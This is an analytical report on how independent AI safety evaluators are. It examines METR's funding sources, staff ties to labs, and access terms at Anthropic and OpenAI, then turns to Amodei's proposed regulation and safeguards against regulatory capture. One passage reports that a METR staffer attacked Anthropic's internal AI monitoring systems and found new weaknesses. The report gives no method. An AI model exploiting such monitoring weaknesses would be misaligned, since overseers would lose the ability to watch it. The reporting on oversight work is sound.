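Anthropic does not pay METR in cash. METR reports on its website that it has never accepted funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier companies. Its policy used to be looser. Its founder, Beth Barnes, once wrote that METR was open to gifts from lab employees, other than senior decision-makers, if those gifts made up less than half of its funding.

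METR accepts free use of AI companies' models, which Gyges thinks is worth millions of dollars. An evaluator needs access to the model it is testing, but METR also uses the models for its own research and engineering, so it would lose something valuable if Anthropic withdrew that access.

Some of METR's money comes from people who own part of Anthropic, or through funders they advise. METR lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which directs Jaan Tallinn's giving, as a source of donations. The link to Dustin Moskovitz is less direct. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* describes a widely read post by the writer Kevin Bass, who claimed that Moskovitz's Anthropic shares help to fund METR through the foundation Good Ventures and the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. Moskovitz replied that the shares were entirely in his foundation and brought him no personal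 benefit. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said the shares had not gone to Coefficient.

METR names neither organisation in its list of donors, though the list is incomplete. Gyges found a $10 million grant to METR from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient had funded, but admitted he could not prove Coefficient meant the money for METR. Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, also funded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. METR became a separate organisation in 2023 and raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it probably depends less on any one donor than it once did.

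The family tie between Anthropic and METR is real but indirect. Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy, is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister. Karnofsky has disclosed this publicly and now works at Anthropic. His marriage connects the company to the former head of an organisation that funded METR's parent, but not to METR's management. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) suggested, without giving evidence, that the auditors and the people they audit had probably shared houses and even beds.

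The staff ties are closer. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) reports that METR employs former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In a passage that Gyges quotes, METR acknowledged "strong social ties" between some of its staff and AI companies' employees, and said that it shared a research centre with some of them. Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) adds, citing METR's disclosures, that one member of the team assessing Anthropic before its stock-market listing was talking to the company about a job. Under American professional standards, an accountant in that position would have to leave the audit.

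METR's stated policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports. Barnes has explained that METR must hire people who might otherwise work at the labs, because outsiders would struggle to follow the companies' technical arguments. That is a good reason to employ such people, but not to let them assess companies they might later join. The evidence shows that METR is less independent than a financial auditor is expected to be, but it does not support the claim that Anthropic controls METR.

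### What evaluators may see and publish

Anthropic announced METR's access on 15 October, and OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other assessors on 16 November. The table compares the terms METR has at Anthropic with those that Apollo Research, a safety organisation, has at OpenAI. The details come from CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

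| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of the company's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data and monitoring records |
| Talking to staff | Employees may share information as they would with a colleague | Pre-approved employees; OpenAI must hear about substantive talks with others |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Internal messages on Slack |
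| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but may redact narrow categories | OpenAI may redact confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

In September, Altman promised employee-like access, but OpenAI's terms fall well short of that. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal. OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

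Anthropic's terms are better, but they apply only to METR. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs Anthropic's permission to publish its reviews. CNA also reports that both companies had earlier sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Both companies also choose their evaluators, and neither gives evaluators any power to stop a model.

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside large banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. The main difference is that Anthropic could end METR's access, while a bank can't send its examiners away. However, ending that access after a harsh report would look terrible.

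Anthropic is working with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, on model evaluations and adversarial testing. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires that evaluators hold no shares in the company and not depend on it. Accenture is too large to need Anthropic's business, but the two have been commercial partners since December 2025, when Accenture planned to train about 30,000 of its staff to use Claude. Accenture therefore has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with a company it evaluates.

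Two of OpenAI's assessors, Transluce and Goodfire, have financial links to its rival Anthropic. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from unrestricted gifts that Anthropic employees made from their personal wealth, and 6% from similar gifts by OpenAI employees. Bak-Coleman notes that Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025. Neither link shows that an assessor is biased, but OpenAI could fairly object if such links influenced a harsh report.

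### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Bass complained that METR's safety reviews of Anthropic were curiously positive, but much of METR's published work is not. METR (2025) did find that the redactions in an early Anthropic report were justified on balance. But in March 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several new weaknesses. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the danger of AI automating research.

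In November METR estimated that Anthropic's AI was advancing about twice as fast as before. The redactions in that report mattered more than those in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which had stated that, apart from exceptions it marked, the four companies it assessed had hidden nothing important to its conclusions. The November report warned that some of the findings that most informed METR's view of the risk "were redacted", as quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, but accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check.

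These reviews are good evidence that METR is willing to embarrass Anthropic. They are weaker evidence that it would contradict the company's political positions, because a warning that AI is accelerating also supports Amodei's case for pacing. A finding that one of his proposed rules was unnecessary would be stronger evidence of METR's independence.

### The principles in Amodei's November essay

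Amodei's November proposals would replace some of these voluntary arrangements with law. Besides the speed limit on AI that improves AI, they include four requirements, summarised by Hot Air:

- Companies would assess the risks before they trained a new frontier model or used it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models and could block dangerous ones, even from internal use.
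- Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, who would work for the government or for an organisation it had licensed.
- An agency would set safety and security requirements for each level of capability and block models that did not meet them.

Amodei also wants any federal law to be "primarily" a floor, leaving states free to go further in most areas. He would keep existing liability in full, so a company that obeyed the new law could still have to pay for harm its carelessness caused. He disagrees both with Ball, who would give certified developers a liability shield, and with anyone who thinks liability alone is enough.

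These two commitments weaken the claim that Anthropic wants rules to protect itself. A company with that aim would usually prefer a single federal rule that overrode stricter state laws and protected it from lawsuits. But they don't settle the matter, because a rich company can afford to comply with fifty sets of rules and hire many lawyers more easily than a challenger can, unless the laws exempt the challenger.

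The charge against the network of donors and evaluators still applies, because few organisations could qualify for a licence today and METR would be an obvious candidate. Conrad Stosz objected to companies choosing their own evaluators. They would keep some of that power if they could pick from a licensed list, but his objection would mostly disappear if the government assigned the evaluators.

People who fear the state have more to worry about under these proposals, since an agency could stop a company from even training a model. Amodei would make the agency follow a defined administrative process, but how well that protected a company would depend on whether it could appeal to an independent judge. People who distrust a technical elite would also have reason to worry, because specialists would decide which models were too capable, though under a law passed by elected legislators.

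thezvi supports independent audits of risk reports but asks who would do the auditing and who would decide whether a report was good enough. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's SB 53 and kept a separate policy of its own. A company could similarly meet a legal duty to report with a document that told officials little.

### Safeguards against capture

Wei and colleagues recommended building technical expertise in government and civil society, independent funding for organisations that work on AI, stronger transparency and ethics rules, better access to policymaking for civil society, and procedural safeguards. These recommendations were general, but most have a practical use here.

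Experts are expensive to hire because an agency has to compete with AI companies for them. A levy could pay for them without letting companies choose who received the money. Taking 0.1% of Anthropic's annualized revenue as of August would raise $65 million a year, almost as much as METR raised from donors in six months. An agency could collect the money from every frontier developer and assign evaluators at random, as the researchers did in Gujarat. It might first have to train more evaluators, because so few are qualified.

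Ethics rules could close a gap that Bak-Coleman found in AEF-1, a standard for AI evaluators. Its employment check covers current employees of the company being evaluated, but not people who recently left or are discussing a job there. The scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors to declare competing interests from the previous 48 months. An AI law could require the same of evaluators and bar them from assessing a company while they are negotiating a job with it.

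Civil society groups could have a right to comment on testing criteria before an agency adopts them and to challenge the agency's decisions in court. Redactions also need an outside check. METR may say publicly that it considers a redaction unjustified, but it can't reveal what Anthropic removed, so readers can't judge for themselves who is right. A judge with a security clearance could read the full report and order the company to restore anything it had no good reason to hide.
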